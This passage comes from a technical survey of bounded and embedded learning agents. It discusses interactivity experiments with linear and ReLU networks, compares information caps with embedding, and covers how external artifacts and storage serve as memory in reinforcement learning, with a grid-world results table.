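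The paper also proves that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In the proof for automata, however, an agent has stopped learning only if its internal state no longer changes. By this definition, the recording device never stops learning, because its internal state changes at every step to keep its place in the recording.

### The experiment with linear and ReLU networks

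Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, so the experiment replaces it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor that estimates the agent's future behaviour. To score a possible future, the agent compares a frozen copy of the predictor with a copy that keeps learning. Interactivity is now the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. A recording scores zero once the predictor predicts it perfectly. A predictor that has stopped learning also scores zero, but this part of the result follows from how the score is defined, since the two copies are identical.

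The agent in the experiment had no outside world. Its only input was its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, which a neural network turned into the next action. At each step, the agent simulated ten future actions, adjusted the network to raise the score, acted, and updated its predictor. The predictor was linear, meaning its output was a weighted sum of its inputs.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep network for choosing actions. Each layer of a deep linear network computes only weighted sums. A ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more complicated rules. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, while the ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed. The linear networks' actions formed slowly changing waves. A fixed linear predictor could follow these waves for a short time, but only a learning one could follow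 them for long. The ReLU networks' actions showed no predictable structure. Widening the linear networks raised their interactivity slightly, and deepening them raised it a lot.

The experiment shows that some networks can keep up this kind of change and bigger ones do it better. It is weak evidence against ReLU networks in general. The networks had at most four layers, but adjusting them over ten simulated steps meant passing corrections through the equivalent of up to 40. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may explain part of the difference between linear and ReLU networks. The linear predictor may also have favoured linear networks. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. Neither the theorems nor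 the experiment tests this.

### Limits set by hand and limits from embedding

An explicit cap of B bits let Wen and colleagues calculate the exact loss for a drifting quantity, and let Kutay and colleagues calculate the exact value of each bit to a robot on a ring. But researchers must choose what to cap, and on the ring, a cap on the number of memory states restricts the robot much more than a cap of the same size on average mutual information. Lewandowski and colleagues add that information caps are hard to measure and enforce outside problems simple enough to solve exactly. A fixed cap also prevents researchers from studying how an agent would benefit from more hardware. Kumar and colleagues leave their computational limit unspecified because the scarcest resource might be processing, memory or communication, depending on the technology.

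Embedding avoids this choice and applies to every finite agent in a universal and local world, but its results are much less specific. The theorem on interactivity contains an unspecified fraction and unspecified constants, and nobody can compute the quantity it bounds. It also doesn't give the reward an agent could earn in any particular task. The two approaches can work together, since embedding explains why every agent has some finite B, and the explicit formulas show how much that B limits the agent.

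Orseau and Ring proposed an earlier embedded model, space-time embedded intelligence, in 2012. In their model, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. The best agent is the program of limited length that has the highest expected value once placed in the environment. This resembles bounded optimality, except that the environment may later rewrite the program. The model extends AIXI and, like AIXI, defines an ideal agent but gives no practical way to find it. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that this work did not address learning with limited capacity. Their model does, but it replaces value with interactivity.

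### Storing information in the surroundings

The automaton's internal state occupies a fixed set of cells, but the automaton can change cells outside that set and observe them later, which can greatly increase what it can compute. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a control unit with finitely many states, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. The control unit is small, but with the tape it can carry out any computation.

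In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study information stored outside the agent in reinforcement learning. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made another particular observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page corner knows she saw that page unfolded before. They prove that an agent whose history contains an artifact can drop one earlier observation from its record and predict the next observation just as well.

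The theorem counts observations rather than bits. The artifact already determines the dropped observation, so an efficient record of the history would have used no bits to store it. The proof also assumes that the artifact determines when the earlier observation happened, which a folded page usually doesn't.

Their experiments measure the effect on learning. An agent searches a 13-by-13 grid for a hidden goal and sees a noisy black-and-white image of its immediate surroundings. In some versions, a path is also visible. The agents in the table choose actions by adding up weighted pixels, and the number of weights per action measures their capacity. The figures are average total rewards over 30 runs.

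| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path to the goal | Random path | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights and no path. But the researchers drew that path, so it gave the agent directions to a goal it had never found, rather than a record of its own experience. Random paths also helped most agents, probably because they made places easier to recognise.

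The fading trail is a better test of memory because the agent makes it by moving. With the paper's settings, each marked pixel has about a 0.7% chance of being erased at each step, so half the marks are gone after about 100 steps. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than one with 400 weights and no trail. This was the only statistically significant result in the trail's favor, and it is weaker than it looks because, without a trail, the agent with 400 weights happened to earn less than the one with 256.

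The weighted-pixel experiment also can't separate the effects of memory and sensing, because an agent with 16 weights sees only 16 pixels, while one with 576 weights sees all 576. Martin and colleagues also tested neural networks that always saw the full image. In those tests, the shortest path raised the average reward of a three-layer network with 16 units per layer from 3,658 to 4,313.

An agent can use external storage only by observing it, so reading it back takes up sensor bandwidth that the agent can't use to observe anything else. If the sensor passes R bits per step, reading M stored bits takes at least M/R steps. At 10 bits per step, reading a million bits takes at least 100,000 steps. In any single step, the agent can act on at most the B bits in its memory and the R bits in its current observation, however much it has stored externally.

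The robot on the ring shows when this is worthwhile. With 2 bits of memory, it is right 25% of the time when no beacon appears. Suppose it can also write 2 bits on a board that it can see from every position, so that its memory and the board together can record all 16 positions. If its sensor can show the board and its latest movement in the same step, the robot is always right, and its total discounted reward rises from 4.60 to 10. If the sensor can show only one of them per step, the robot gains nothing by reading the board, because it would know where it was before the move but not how far it had gone. With seven equally likely moves, it would be right only one time in seven.
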